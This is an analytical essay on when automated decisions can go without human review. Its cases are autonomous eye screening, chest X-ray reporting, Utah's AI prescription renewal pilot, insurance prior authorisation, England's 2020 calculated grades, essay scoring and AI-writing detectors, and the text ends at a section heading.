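Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina, a condition called diabetic retinopathy, and early treatment prevents much of the resulting blindness. In 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, now called LumineticsCore, to detect the condition without a clinician interpreting the images. It was the agency's first authorisation of an autonomous diagnostic AI in any field. According to I.M. Matters' *First AI device approved to detect diabetic retinopathy* (2018), clinic staff photograph the patient's eyes, and the software gives one of two results: referral to an eye specialist for more than mild disease, or rescreening in 12 months for the other patients.

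*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) describes the trial that supported the authorisation. Abràmoff founded the company that makes the system. The researchers enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites, where existing staff took the photographs after four hours of training. For comparison, an expert reading centre graded separate, wider images taken by professional photographers. Of the 819 patients with complete results, 198 had disease that required a referral. The system detected 173 of them and missed 25. It also referred 65 of the 621 patients who did not need a referral.

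The missed cases were mostly milder. The system flagged all 16 patients with the most advanced form of the disease, but 16 patients are too few to show that it would rarely miss such a case. An almost identical version had found 97% of cases in a laboratory study, compared with 87% in this study. Abràmoff and colleagues attribute the drop partly to the stricter reference images and to photographs taken by ordinary clinic staff, so the lower figure is the better guide to how the system would perform in a clinic.

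In the trial, the software could not use the photographs of 33 patients. Ten of them had the disease, a slightly higher share than among the other patients, so a clinic that treated "no result" as a negative result would have sent ten people home with untreated disease. The software also gave negative results to six patients with a possible sign of glaucoma and 13 with changes that can accompany macular degeneration. The researchers estimate that about two of the six had glaucoma. The software was working as intended, since it checks only for diabetic eye disease, but a patient could easily take a negative result to mean healthy eyes.

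The FDA's limits on use address some of these hazards. The text republished by Innolitics, a medical software consultancy, restricts the system to adults with no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy and to a single camera model. Patients with blurred vision, floaters or previous eye injections should not be screened with it. Drug Discovery and Development reported that pregnant patients should not be either, because their disease can progress very rapidly, and that everyone still needs complete eye examinations at 40 and 60. These limits replace part of a specialist's judgement, but only if clinic staff ask the right questions before taking the photographs.

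Rescreening can catch missed cases only after a delay. Suppose a clinic screens 2,000 people a year and 200 of them have the disease. At the trial's miss rate, the software would miss about 25 of them before the first of those patients was due back. Rescreening may then catch some, but the software could miss the same eye again.

*AI and Human Oversight* (Kandikatla and Radeljić, 2025) recommends that a physician check the output of retinal screening to avoid false positives, considering the patient's own account and a physical examination. This suits an eye clinic, but a primary care doctor often cannot read a retinal photograph, and an eye specialist will examine every referred patient anyway. False negatives are more dangerous, and a primary care doctor is poorly placed to find them. Having a specialist regrade a sample of the negative results would be a useful check.

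*Artificial intelligence in retinal care*, a 2026 review, reports that the maker, having taken the clinician out of the decision, assumes liability by contract, which the review calls exceptional. It also reports that the company claims more than 1,000 clinics as users. Accepting liability is fair to doctors who cannot check the result, and it gives the company a financial reason to find errors. A clinic that ignored the limits on the system's use should not expect the same protection.

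Later evidence broadly supports the original accuracy figures. According to Innolitics' *IDx-DR v2.3*, a newer version found 87.7% of cases, compared with 87.4% for the old one, but produced a result for slightly fewer patients. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* describes a new study at eight primary care sites, which the company ran when it paired its software with a cheaper handheld camera that captures less of the retina. In *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy*, Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues (2026) tested a rival system on more than 1,200 patients, again with the maker's own staff among the researchers. *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints*, a 2026 paper that presents a method for detecting signs of the disease in retinal images, points out that such systems gain speed and reach but lose continual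 feedback from clinicians. A clinic that never regrades images cannot know whether its miss rate resembles the trial's.

### Chest X-rays reported without a radiologist

ChestLink, made by the Lithuanian company Oxipit, issues reports without a radiologist only for chest X-rays that it classifies as normal with high confidence. A radiologist reads all the others. Oxipit obtained European certification for this use in 2022.

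*Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI* (Plesner et al., 2023) tested AI software on past X-rays from 1,529 patients at Danish hospitals. Specialist radiologists had judged 1,100 of them abnormal and 429 normal. The software correctly cleared 120 normal scans, about 8% of the total, and wrongly cleared 10 abnormal ones, one of which showed a critical finding. The hospitals' original reports had missed 28% of the abnormal scans, though some of those omissions were probably deliberate, since a radiologist may leave out an old scar unrelated to the patient's complaint.

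The software missed 10 of 1,100 abnormal scans, a sensitivity of 99.1%. But it would have issued 130 automatic reports, and 10 of them, nearly 8%, would have been wrong. This error rate is high because most of these hospital patients had abnormal scans. If only 100 of every 1,000 scans were abnormal, as might happen in primary care, the same software would issue about 253 automatic reports per 1,000 scans, and roughly one would be wrong.

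*Using AI to Identify Unremarkable Chest Radiographs for Automatic Reporting* (Plesner et al., 2024) tested a different commercial tool on 1,961 patients at different levels of caution. The last three columns below are calculated from its results.

| Abnormal scans sent to a radiologist | Normal scans cleared | Share of all scans automated | Abnormal scans missed | Share of automatic reports that are wrong |
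|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 24.5% | 9% | 1 | 1% |
| 99.0% | 47.1% | 18% | 12 | 3% |
| 98.0% | 52.7% | 21% | 25 | 6% |

The last step, from 99% to 98%, automates about 54 more scans, but 13 of those are abnormal, which is too many to justify the extra automation. A hospital that looked only at the averages might not notice this, because even at the least cautious setting only 6% of automatic reports are wrong.

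At all three settings, the tool made no more critical misses than the original radiology reports. But when its overall sensitivity was closer to the radiologists', its mistakes were on average more serious than theirs. Both studies used old scans, so no patient went untreated because of an automatic report. The doctor who ordered the X-ray may also look at it, which could catch some misses. A hospital that counts on this should check that its doctors do so.

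### Utah's prescription renewals

Since January 2026, Utah residents have been able to renew prescriptions through Doctronic, an AI service, under the state's "regulatory sandbox", which lets officials suspend certain rules for a trial period. A patient picks one of about 190 medicines, answers questions and pays $4. The AI may renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but may not change the treatment or start a new one, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026).

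The list of medicines is the first safeguard. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) states that the list excludes controlled substances, injectables, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. The last exclusion is incomplete, since the memorandum proposes requiring a blood test around the first refill of chlorthalidone, a diuretic on the list, and current laboratory values for three drugs that prevent blood clots. It also proposes removing flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats. The list had already passed a review by several doctors and pharmacists before the memorandum proposed these changes.

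The second safeguard is physician review, which the state planned to relax in stages. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) reports that doctors employed by Doctronic review the first 250 requests in each group of medicines before a prescription goes out and the next 1,000 afterwards. Later they would check only a random sample. In every phase, the AI must pass a case to a physician if the case is complex, falls outside the guidelines or contains conflicting information. Medical Economics (2026) reported that patients the AI does not clear can have a free video visit.

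Nonalgorithmic quotes a critique in *JAMA Internal Medicine* on the limits of such escalation: "Rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see." The AI has the pharmacy's dispensing record and what the patient reports, but the state's officials acknowledge that a dispensing record does not reliably contain recent test results, new diagnoses or a specialist's decision to stop a drug. They also concede that this information matters most in chronic disease, which is what the pilot covers.

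In the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations, according to state results reported in TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. In the other 9%, the physician wanted more information, such as a laboratory result. The company's figure of 97% counts a renewal as appropriate if either the first or a second physician approved it, as Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* explains. Two doctors can reasonably differ, but accepting the more lenient opinion can only raise the agreement rate.

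Neither figure measures whether the renewals were safe. The physicians judged each case on the information the AI had gathered, so a kidney problem missing from the record could mislead both the AI and the physicians. The American College of Physicians (ACP) opposes letting an AI approve renewals without a physician's review at the time, partly because a doctor may discover while handling a refill request that a condition has worsened.

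In more recent data, covering January to September, the AI completed fewer than 600 of 2,317 requests, according to Nonalgorithmic, which cites the public radio station KUER. Reviewers flagged 13 renewals over safety concerns, and both physicians disagreed with the AI on all 13. If the AI completed all of these, they would make up more than 2% of its completed renewals. Ten volunteer clinicians are now reviewing the company's figures for the state.

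By spring, Utah had received no reports of serious safety incidents and had no robust evidence of benefits, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. But doctors were approving every renewal at the time, and the pilot was still in that first phase in August. The lack of reported incidents therefore reflects the AI and its reviewers working together. It cannot show how safe the AI would be alone, which the state needs to know before it relaxes the checks.

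The system may also change before then. Physicians considered 31% of the AI's escalations overly cautious, and one of the company's founders told Fierce Healthcare that they could "tune the system" to approve more. State officials said they were in no hurry. Every such adjustment reduces the safety margin for the sake of convenience, and agreement rates measured before the change would no longer apply.

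Eleven of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend the pilot. Perrone (2026) reported in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* that the board learned of the pilot from the news and that none of the five specialists overseeing it was a doctor. The state refused, pointing to the physicians who reviewed every case, and has since formed a working group with the board.

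Responsibility is much less clear for Doctronic than for the eye-screening system. Doctronic carries malpractice insurance, but its terms of service denied any doctor–patient relationship and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. In May, state officials proposed that these clauses should not apply to renewals. According to Nonalgorithmic, critics writing in late August still described terms that contained both clauses.

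In October, Utah approved further pilots, including one for first prescriptions of acne treatment, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026). KLIF's *Can AI Prescribe Medicine?* (2026) notes that a doctor must review every case in the acne pilot. This is sensible because a first prescription requires a diagnosis, and no doctor has already judged the drug suitable.

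### Clinicians alone, clinicians with AI, and AI alone

Many experiments that compare doctors with AI use written cases. In *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* (2025), Goh and colleagues randomly assigned 92 doctors to work through five such cases with or without the language model GPT-4. Doctors with the model scored 6.5 percentage points higher than those without it. The model alone scored about the same as the doctors who used it, so on these cases adding a doctor made little difference to the model's average score.

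That result depends on the advice being good. Qazi and colleagues (2025) gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases with advice from an AI. For half of the doctors, they planted errors in the advice on three cases. Those doctors scored about 73%, compared with 85% for the doctors who received correct advice, even though all 44 had been trained in using AI.

Real patient records are a harder test because nobody has edited them into a clear narrative. In *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks of a physician*, Brodeur and colleagues gave OpenAI's o1 model the records of fewer than 80 emergency patients in Boston. With only the information available at triage, the model named the right diagnosis or a very close one in about two-thirds of cases, while two experienced doctors did so in about half. Today's models are considerably stronger. In the study, however,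 the model only read what nurses and doctors had written down and did not treat any patients.

Two large studies involved patients under treatment. In Kenya, Korom and colleagues (2025) studied 39,849 visits to Penda Health clinics, where some clinicians had an AI model that warned them of possible mistakes. Independent physicians judged that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. The share of patients who later reported not feeling better was only slightly lower with the tool, and the difference could have been due to chance.

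The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned more than 100,000 women to two methods of breast cancer screening. In one group, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the other, AI software rated the risk, and usually only one radiologist read the low-risk images, which cut the reading workload by 44%. According to the final results, published in *The Lancet* in January 2026, 82 cancers appeared between screening rounds in the AI group and 93 in the other group. Screening might have caught many of these cancers. This is strong evidence that Sweden can safely do without the second reader for most women. At least one radiologist still read every image, so the trial did not test AI deciding alone.

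A method with better average accuracy can also make more of the worst errors. Suppose doctors are wrong in 1,000 of 10,000 cases, and 5 of those errors are fatal. An AI that is wrong in only 600 cases but makes 15 fatal errors would be more accurate but kill three times as many patients. In a trial of 500 cases, we would expect less than one fatal error from either, so the AI would look better. A trial can therefore be large enough to compare average accuracy but too small to compare fatal errors. Even MASAI, with 100,000 women, could not show whether the difference of 11 cancers was real.

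*First, Do NOHARM* (Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested 31 language models on 100 real questions that primary care doctors had sent to specialists. Specialists rated how harmful each possible action would be. The worst model gave advice with potential for severe harm in about 22% of cases. Roughly three-quarters of the errors were omissions, such as failing to order an important test. The best models did better on safety than generalist doctors, which favours automation. But a model's score on standard medical tests predicted its safety only moderately well, so a hospital that picked the highest-scoring model might not get the safest one.

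### Patients who have no clinician

All of these comparisons assume that a clinician is available. Fewer than half of Americans with diabetes have the recommended eye examinations, according to Abràmoff and colleagues. For the others, the alternative to the software is usually no examination. If a regulator withholds the system because it misses some cases, the cases it would have found also go undetected.

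How much such a system helps depends on how many patients follow up on its referrals. Suppose 200 of 1,000 people with diabetes need to see an eye specialist, and 100 of those 200 reach one because they attend regular examinations. If the clinic instead screened everyone with software that finds 87% of cases, it would refer 174 of the 200. If fewer than about 57% of those 174 followed up, fewer than 100 would reach a specialist.

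A small American trial called ACCESS suggests that attendance can be high enough. *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* notes that all the young people offered AI screening at their diabetes clinic completed it. Only 22% of the comparison group, who received a referral and education, had an eye examination within six months. Of the 25 participants whom the AI flagged, 16 (64%) went on to see an eye specialist, though 25 people are too few to give a precise figure. Participants were aged 8 to 21, below the age range that the FDA had authorised in 2018. *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases real-world specialist clinic productivity in a cluster-randomized trial* (2023) found that specialists could also treat more patients per hour when the software had already identified patients who did not need a specialist.

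Utah's officials make a similar argument for prescriptions. They cite an estimate that 22% of the state's adults have no primary care provider, and another that links missed medication to about 125,000 American deaths a year. Automatic renewals could prevent at most some of these deaths, since people stop taking medicines for many reasons. Doctronic's own co-founder attributes only about 30% of the problem to difficulty getting a prescription, and that includes cost. Utah also already lets pharmacists dispense an emergency refill of up to 30 days or the quantity last dispensed, so patients who can't get a renewal don't always go without their medicine.

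The officials used this argument to reject a rule that the AI must have access to a patient's medical record or the patient must first see a clinician online. The rule would have excluded some of the people with the least access to care. They recommended that Doctronic offer both options and record why patients decline. This is a reasonable compromise for low-risk drugs. But when a drug's safe dose depends on kidney function, the service may be most dangerous for the patients who need it most, because patients without a doctor also have no recent blood test.

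The argument applies only to people who would otherwise go without care. A hospital that replaces its radiologists with ChestLink cannot make this argument, because its patients already had someone to read their scans.

### Who may refuse to pay for treatment

American health insurers often require doctors to get approval before providing a treatment, a process called prior authorisation. California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, lets insurers use AI in these reviews but forbids the software to deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another health professional competent in the clinical issue, may make that decision. The insurer must also base the decision on the patient's own history and circumstances, not solely on data about groups of patients.

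Other states have passed similar laws. Texas forbids automated systems from making a denial "wholly or partly". Since July 2026, Arizona has required a medical director to review each denial personally, exercise independent judgement and not rely solely on anyone else's recommendation. These state laws generally do not apply to plans that large employers fund themselves or to Medicare Advantage, which has its own federal rules.

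The danger is that a clinician signs denials without reading them. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the insurer Cigna had spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each of more than 300,000 claims they rejected over two months, using a system that matched diagnoses to approved procedures. Cigna replied that the system sped up payment for routine procedures and that patients had already received the care. SB 1120 would make such denials harder to defend, since nobody can consider a patient's history in 1.2 seconds, but it sets no minimum review time. An insurer could also use targets to press its reviewers to follow the software, as the families suing over nH Predict allege.

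Patients rarely correct these errors themselves. According to KFF, a health research organisation, Medicare Advantage insurers fully or partly denied 3.2 million requests in 2023. Patients or their doctors appealed fewer than 12% of the denials, and insurers overturned about 82% of those they reconsidered. Insurers therefore overturned roughly one in ten of all denials, and nobody knows how many of the others were wrong.

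There is a good case for automating only approvals. A doctor who has examined the patient has already recommended the treatment, so an automatic approval leaves a clinician's decision in place, while an automatic denial overrides it. A wrong denial can also leave a patient without treatment, whereas a wrong approval may waste money or expose someone to an unnecessary operation, but the patient and doctor can still decide against it. SB 1120 permits this arrangement, and in 2025 a large group of American insurers pledged to issue at least 80% of electronic approvals in real time by 2027 for complete requests.

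Approval-only systems still affect the requests they don't approve. A reviewer who knows that the software approves most requests may assume something is wrong with the rest, much as visa officers in Croydon looked harder at red applications. To test for this, the insurer could give reviewers some unmarked requests that the software would have approved and see how many they refuse. It should also track how long the unapproved requests wait, because an insurer that set the software to approve very little could delay treatment without denying anything.

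Even when a clinician must make the decision to refuse coverage, that clinician may work for a company that gains financially from refusals. In January 2026 the US government began a trial called WISeR, in which technology companies use AI to help review certain treatments for patients on traditional Medicare in six states. A licensed clinician must make every decision to refuse coverage, but Medicare pays the companies a share of the spending they prevent.

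## Examinations, admissions and student discipline

Schools and universities also use scores both to help students and to make decisions against them. Suppose a program gives a pupil's essay 3 out of 10 when it deserves 7. If the essay is a draft and the score is feedback for the teacher, the pupil may get a writing lesson they don't need. If the score counts towards a final grade, the error stays on the pupil's record. If a university selects applicants by such scores, the pupil may lose a place, and the course may have started by the time anybody finds the mistake. If another program reports that a chatbot probably wrote the essay, the pupil may have to answer a charge of cheating.

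Under the European Commission's draft guidelines on the AI Act, software that gives feedback during a course is generally not high-risk, while software that proposes grades for work that counts is. For example, a learning assistant that reports on pupils' strengths and weaknesses after each unit is high-risk if the teacher also uses the reports to decide end-of-year grades. A teacher who began using an ordinary feedback tool this way would make its errors more consequential, even though the software had not changed.

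### England's calculated grades in 2020

In March 2020 the British government cancelled that summer's exams in England because of the coronavirus. The exams included A levels, which pupils usually take at 18 and which decide most university places. The education secretary directed Ofqual, England's qualifications regulator, to have grades awarded without exams or excessive grade inflation.

Ofqual designed a statistical model for this, a set of formulas with no machine learning. Its rules required every exam board to apply the model. Pupils who disliked the result could not choose their teachers' grade instead, though they could sit an exam in the autumn.

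For each subject, schools submitted the grade they judged each pupil would most likely have achieved and each pupil's rank among classmates. Ofqual wanted the ranking because research suggests that teachers compare pupils more accurately than they predict grades. In larger classes, the ranking affected the result but the predicted grade did not.

Ofqual's technical report, *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020), works through the example of a school with 35 A-level pupils in one subject. The calculation for grade C went like this:

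1. Over the previous three years, 74.2% of the school's pupils in the subject had achieved a C or better.
2. National data linked pupils' results at 16 to their later A-level grades. On that basis, 62.6% of the school's earlier pupils and 68.1% of its current ones would be expected to get at least a C, a rise of 5.5 percentage points.
3. Only 89% of the current pupils had earlier results on record, so the model counted 89% of the rise, or 4.9 points. That made the predicted share 79.1%.
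4. In a class of 35, 79.1% is 27.7 pupils, so the top 28 in the teachers' ranking received at least a C.

In general, if c is the school's past share at a grade, p and q are the shares expected of its past and current pupils, and r is the proportion with earlier results, the predicted share is

c + r(q − p).

Repeating this for every grade gave the school three A*s, five As, nine Bs, eleven Cs, four Ds, two Es and one fail. Exam boards then adjusted the grade boundaries so that national results in each subject came close to a national prediction.

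In this example, the pupil ranked 35th fails, even if the teachers expected a D, because about one in 22 of the school's earlier pupils had failed. A pupil's own results at 16 counted only as part of the group's results.

The method could be just as hard on the best pupil in a school with weak past results. In a class of 20, the top-ranked pupil could get an A* only if the predicted share of A*s was at least about 2.5%, or half a pupil, which rounded up to one. Teachers could rank an exceptional pupil first, but the ranking could not show how far ahead that pupil was.

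### Small classes

Past results are a poor guide when they come from a handful of pupils, so the model relied on teachers' grades for very small classes. It measured class size by the harmonic mean of the number of pupils entered that year and the total entered over the earlier years, an average that stays low if either number is low. If the result was below 5, pupils received their teachers' grades. If it was above 15, the statistical prediction alone determined how many pupils got each grade. Between 5 and 15, the model combined the teachers' grades with the prediction. For example, a class of eight in a school that had entered 24 pupils over the previous three years had a size of 12, and its teachers' grades had a weight of 30%.

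If a school entered the same number of pupils every year, they would get their teachers' grades if there were three or fewer of them, and the model's grades if there were ten or more.

This was a reasonable response to weak statistics, but it favoured small classes because teachers' grades were generous. Nationally, teachers had put 37.7% of A-level entries at A or A*, compared with 25.2% of actual results in 2019. The share of A*s was 19 percentage points above the statistical prediction in Latin, where 72% of schools had a small entry, and 0.2 points above it in mathematics, where 9% did. The share of grades at A or above rose by 4.7 points at independent schools and 0.3 points at sixth-form and further education colleges.

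Ofqual could have kept national results level by marking larger classes down further, but rejected this as unfair to the pupils in them. Ofqual (2020) acknowledged to Parliament's education committee that the treatment of small classes had particularly benefited private schools. It added that the model had still reduced their advantage overall, compared with using teachers' grades for everyone.

### 281,000 lower grades

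Of the 718,276 A-level grades, 58.7% matched the teachers' assessment, 2.2% were higher and 39.1% (about 281,000) were lower. Roughly 25,000 were lower by two grades or more.

A grade below the teachers' assessment was not necessarily wrong. Almost all the teachers Ofqual interviewed said they had generally predicted how pupils would do on a good day, but some pupils would have had a bad day in the exam. When Ofqual tested the model on 2019 data, excluding schools with fewer than ten entries, the model predicted more than 90% of grades to within one grade in 51 of 55 subjects. But that test assumed teachers' rankings were correct, and an error of one grade can be enough for a pupil to lose a university place.

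Ofqual had also expected some clearly anomalous results. It estimated that the problem of bright students in historically low-attaining schools affected about 0.2% of grades, but said it could not tell in advance which of them to change, and left those cases to appeals. The Office for Statistics Regulation, the UK's statistics regulator, found in *Ensuring statistical models command public confidence* (2021) that there had been little human review of individual results before their release, and called the resulting concerns predictable. Teachers had supplied information, but nobody routinely examined a pupil's calculated grade before it took effect, so these were in substance fully automated decisions.

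Appeals could correct a wrong entry or a calculation error. But Ofqual's spring guidance, *Summer 2020 grades for GCSE, AS and A level* (2020), ruled out appeals against the model itself or against a teacher's ranking. Ofqual reasoned that teachers were best placed to judge their pupils, and that moving one pupil up the ranking would push others down, who would then need their own appeals. Ofqual later refined the process, but it could not easily have helped the pupil ranked 35th. The school's data, the ranking and the arithmetic could all be correct, because the fault lay in basing one person's grade on what other people had achieved. Without an exam, there was little agreed evidence to use instead. Even if only a tenth of the lowered grades had led to appeals, exam boards would have had 28,000 cases to settle before universities filled their places.

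Results came out on 13 August. Four days later Ofqual abandoned the model, as the withdrawn guidance page *Awarding qualifications in summer 2020* (2020) records. Pupils received their teachers' grade unless the calculated one was higher, according to Ofqual's *Annual Report and Accounts 2020 to 2021* (2021). This reversed every downgrade but restored the differences between generous and strict teachers that the model was meant to remove.

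Ofqual's chair, Roger Taylor, concluded that a better algorithm would not have made the results much more acceptable, because pupils had no chance to show what they could do. Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland used different models and withdrew them too, which supports this view. However, all four models relied heavily on schools' past results, so their failure is weaker evidence about methods that judge a pupil's own work.

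### Automated essay scoring in Texas and Massachusetts

Essay-scoring software judges the pupil's own work. It learns from essays that people have already marked, then predicts the mark those people would give a new one.

Texas began widely using software to score written answers in its state tests in the 2023–24 school year. The Texas Tribune reported in April 2024 that the state had trained the software on about 3,000 answers, each scored twice by people. The software scored every written answer first, and people then rescored about a quarter of them, including answers it had scored with low confidence and answers unlike its training examples, such as those with a lot of slang or words in another language. This kind of deferral can miss an ordinary-looking answer that the software scores wrongly with high confidence.

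Massachusetts had an error of that less visible kind in 2025. Software scores the essays in the state's MCAS tests, and people also score 10% of them as a check. In July, a Lowell elementary school teacher noticed that some pupils' scores did not match their essays. According to Boston.com's *More than 1,000 MCAS essays scored incorrectly due to AI mishap* (2025), the district's assistant superintendent, Wendy Crocker-Roberge, reread three of the essays. One score was off by one point and another by two. The third essay had received 0 out of 7, and she gave it a 6.

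The state's education department traced the scores to a temporary technical fault, and its contractor had the affected essays rescored. The fault affected about 1,400 of 750,000 essays, or 0.2%, in 145 districts. The department described this as an average of one or two pupils per district, which is hard to reconcile with an average of nearly ten essays per district. The number of pupils is therefore less certain than the number of essays.

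The 10% check may have failed to reveal the problem first because the faulty scores hardly changed the average agreement between people and software, which is never perfect anyway. If the department chose the essays at random, only about 140 of the 75,000 that people also marked should have had faulty scores. A rule that sent every gap of four points or more to a third marker would probably have exposed the fault, because a person and a working program should rarely differ by that much on a seven-point scale.

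As another safeguard, the department sends schools preliminary results and gives them time to report problems before the scores become final. The teacher in Lowell had both the essays and the scores, and knew enough to doubt a zero. A school that received only a total for each pupil could have attributed the same zero to the pupil having a bad day.

### Ofqual's rule on AI as sole marker

Ofqual's rules would not allow either state's arrangement for the qualifications it regulates in England, at least for essays that no person marks. Ofqual (2024) set out its AI policy in April 2024, and its January 2026 working paper, *Principles of AI use in marking*, restates that using AI as the sole means of determining a student's mark does not comply with its regulations. Ofqual updated the wider policy in July 2026. The e-Assessment Association's *The eAA responds to Ofqual's AI update* welcomed the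 new version, arguing that AI can already make assessment more consistent and that the task now is to build the evidence and governance for using it.

The rule comes from Ofqual's definition of an assessor as a person who marks work or reviews the marks, as Gateway Qualifications' *AI not permitted as the sole marker of learners’ work* explains. Software therefore cannot meet the requirement on its own, however accurate it is.

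The definition also requires the person to make judgements against criteria, which should exclude an examiner who approves marks without reading the work. But it sets no minimum reading time, and an examiner who sees the software's mark first may give a mark closer to it. An exam board could avoid this by having the examiner and the software mark separately, and sending work with large differences to a senior examiner. This costs more than quick approval, but it gives the board two independent marks, and the disagreements show where each marker tends to go wrong.

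### A 1% false alarm rate

AI-writing detectors estimate from the text alone whether a language model produced it. Suppose a university runs 10,000 honest essays through a detector that wrongly flags 1% of them. If nobody investigates the flags, the university will accuse 100 honest students.

Even if a detector's accuracy stays the same, the share of its accusations that are false depends on how common cheating is. If students also hand in 500 essays written by chatbots and the detector finds 80% of them, there are 400 correct accusations and 100 false ones, so one accused student in five is innocent. If there are only 100 such essays, the detector finds 80 of them and still makes 100 false accusations, so more than half of the accused are innocent.

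Vanderbilt University did a similar calculation in 2023, when it switched off Turnitin's detector. It had submitted 75,000 papers to Turnitin the year before, so a 1% false positive rate would have meant about 750 wrongly flagged papers.

The risk to each student also grows with every essay. If false flags were independent, a 1% chance on each essay would give a student a 33% chance of at least one over a degree with 40 essays. They probably aren't independent, because a detector that reacts to plain, regular prose will flag some students repeatedly. Fewer than 33% of students will then be falsely flagged, but a disciplinary panel may well take a student's second flag as confirmation of the first.

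In *GPT Detectors Are Biased against Non-native English Writers* (2023), Weixin Liang and colleagues found that seven AI-text detectors wrongly flagged, on average, 61% of 91 essays written for an English test by non-native speakers, but hardly any essays by American schoolchildren. Detectors have improved since then. In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025), Brian Jabarian and Alex Imas found that the best commercial product they tested almost never wrongly flagged human writing. Because error rates differ between products and between groups of students, a university needs the false-positive rate for its own product and its own students, including those writing in a second language.

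An investigation helps only if it brings in new evidence, such as earlier drafts, notes, or a conversation in which the student explains the argument. A second detector may not provide any, because it may react to the same features of the text. Even if investigators clear 90 of the 100 honest students, ten face punishment for something they did not do, and the other 90 have spent weeks under suspicion. Setting work that is harder to cheat on is usually better. Ofqual's advice note *Artificial intelligence malpractice and assessment* (2026) covers identifying vulnerable assessments and taking reasonable steps to prevent malpractice, as well as managing it.

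### Remote exam monitoring

Monitoring software watches candidates through their webcams, or tracks their typing and screens, and flags behaviour that might indicate cheating. The same arithmetic applies, and the flags are harder to interpret because people look away from the screen for many innocent reasons.

The software may also miss most of the cheating. At the University of Twente in the Netherlands, Laura Bergmans and colleagues (2021) had 30 volunteers sit a monitored exam and told six of them to cheat. The software flagged none of the six, and a person who checked independently caught one. A university relying on the flags in a real exam would have concluded that nobody had cheated. This was a small test of one product, and newer systems may do better.

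Human reviewers can also misread activity records. In 2021 Dartmouth's medical school accused 17 students of cheating on remote exams, largely because its course website had logged activity on their accounts during the exams. It dropped every case after evidence emerged that the students' devices could have generated such activity automatically. A person had reviewed each case before the school charged anyone, but reviewers who do not know how a log can be misleading will tend to treat it as proof.

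### Education under the EU AI Act

The European Commission's draft guidelines give examples of education software that would and would not be high-risk.

| Purpose | High-risk | Not high-risk |
|---|---|---|
| Marking | Proposing grades for work that counts | Averaging marks that teachers have already given |
| Admission | Evaluating applicants' transcripts and test scores | Sorting applications into undergraduate and graduate |
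| Course level | Recommending to a school which class a pupil should join | Suggesting courses to pupils for their own use |
| Cheating | Monitoring candidates during an exam | Checking homework for plagiarism |

Of the two admissions examples, only the software that evaluates transcripts assesses the applicant. Its recommendation can affect who gets in even if an officer makes the decision. The sorting software identifies the type of application, such as undergraduate, and an officer who finds one in the wrong folder can move it. A university should still check what happens to misfiled applications. The Commission's exempt sorting tool also flags duplicates, and if staff delete those without checking them, a wrong flag has the same effect as a rejection.

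The examples on cheating match the stakes less closely. The Act's list covers monitoring "during tests", so it excludes software that checks homework or essays for plagiarism and, by the same reasoning, would exclude most uses of AI-writing detectors, even though a student can be expelled based on the results of either.

The Commission would also exempt software that a supervisor uses to confirm an existing suspicion, reasoning that it merely improves on completed human work. But if the supervisor became suspicious because a candidate kept looking away, and the software reports the same glances, it adds very little evidence. The supervisor may still become much more certain. The Act does ban software that infers emotions in educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons, so exam-monitoring software could not flag candidates for seeming nervous.

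### Consistency, speed and a teacher's knowledge

Software can give the same essay the same mark every time, without favouring particular pupils, which is a real advantage given how much teachers' generosity varied in 2020. Software is also fast. Even after finding the errors in Lowell, Crocker-Roberge said that quick results could help schools plan improvements, but doubted that human scoring of 10% of essays was enough for high-stakes results.

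A teacher knows things about a pupil's essay that the essay itself doesn't show, such as how earlier drafts read or how much help the pupil had. This knowledge can correct a mark or bias it. Exam boards therefore already exclude it from most final exams by having an examiner who has never met the pupil mark the paper. Replacing that examiner with software loses less than replacing the class teacher would.

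Automation is therefore easier to justify for standardised exams than the stakes alone would suggest, provided that people mark enough papers to find faults and that teachers can see the essays and challenge the scores before they become final. Errors in everyday feedback do little harm as long as the teacher can ignore the software. Automation helps least with accusations of cheating, because treating all flagged essays alike does not help a student whose essay was wrongly flagged.

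## Tests before human review is removed

An exam board that has used essay-scoring software alongside examiners for five years may receive very few complaints about its marks. Like the lack of reported incidents in Utah's prescription pilot, that record is weak evidence of how the software would perform without people checking it.

### Why results from assisted use do not transfer

The examiners corrected some of the software's errors before anyone counted them. If software is wrong in 5% of cases and reviewers correct 60% of those errors without adding any of their own, the organisation's records will show an error rate of 2%.

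Staff may also choose when to consult a system. A doctor who opens a risk score only for routine patients never finds out how it performs on puzzling ones. And staff supply facts the system could not have collected itself. When a patient mentions "a funny feeling" in one arm and the triage nurse types "possible cardiac pain", the nurse has done some of the interpretation that the software would otherwise have to do.

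*Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* points out that a high rate of agreement between staff and software may reflect over-reliance. An organisation that wants to remove its reviewers therefore needs new evidence, most of which it can collect while they are still reviewing the software's output.

### Purpose and hazards without the reviewer

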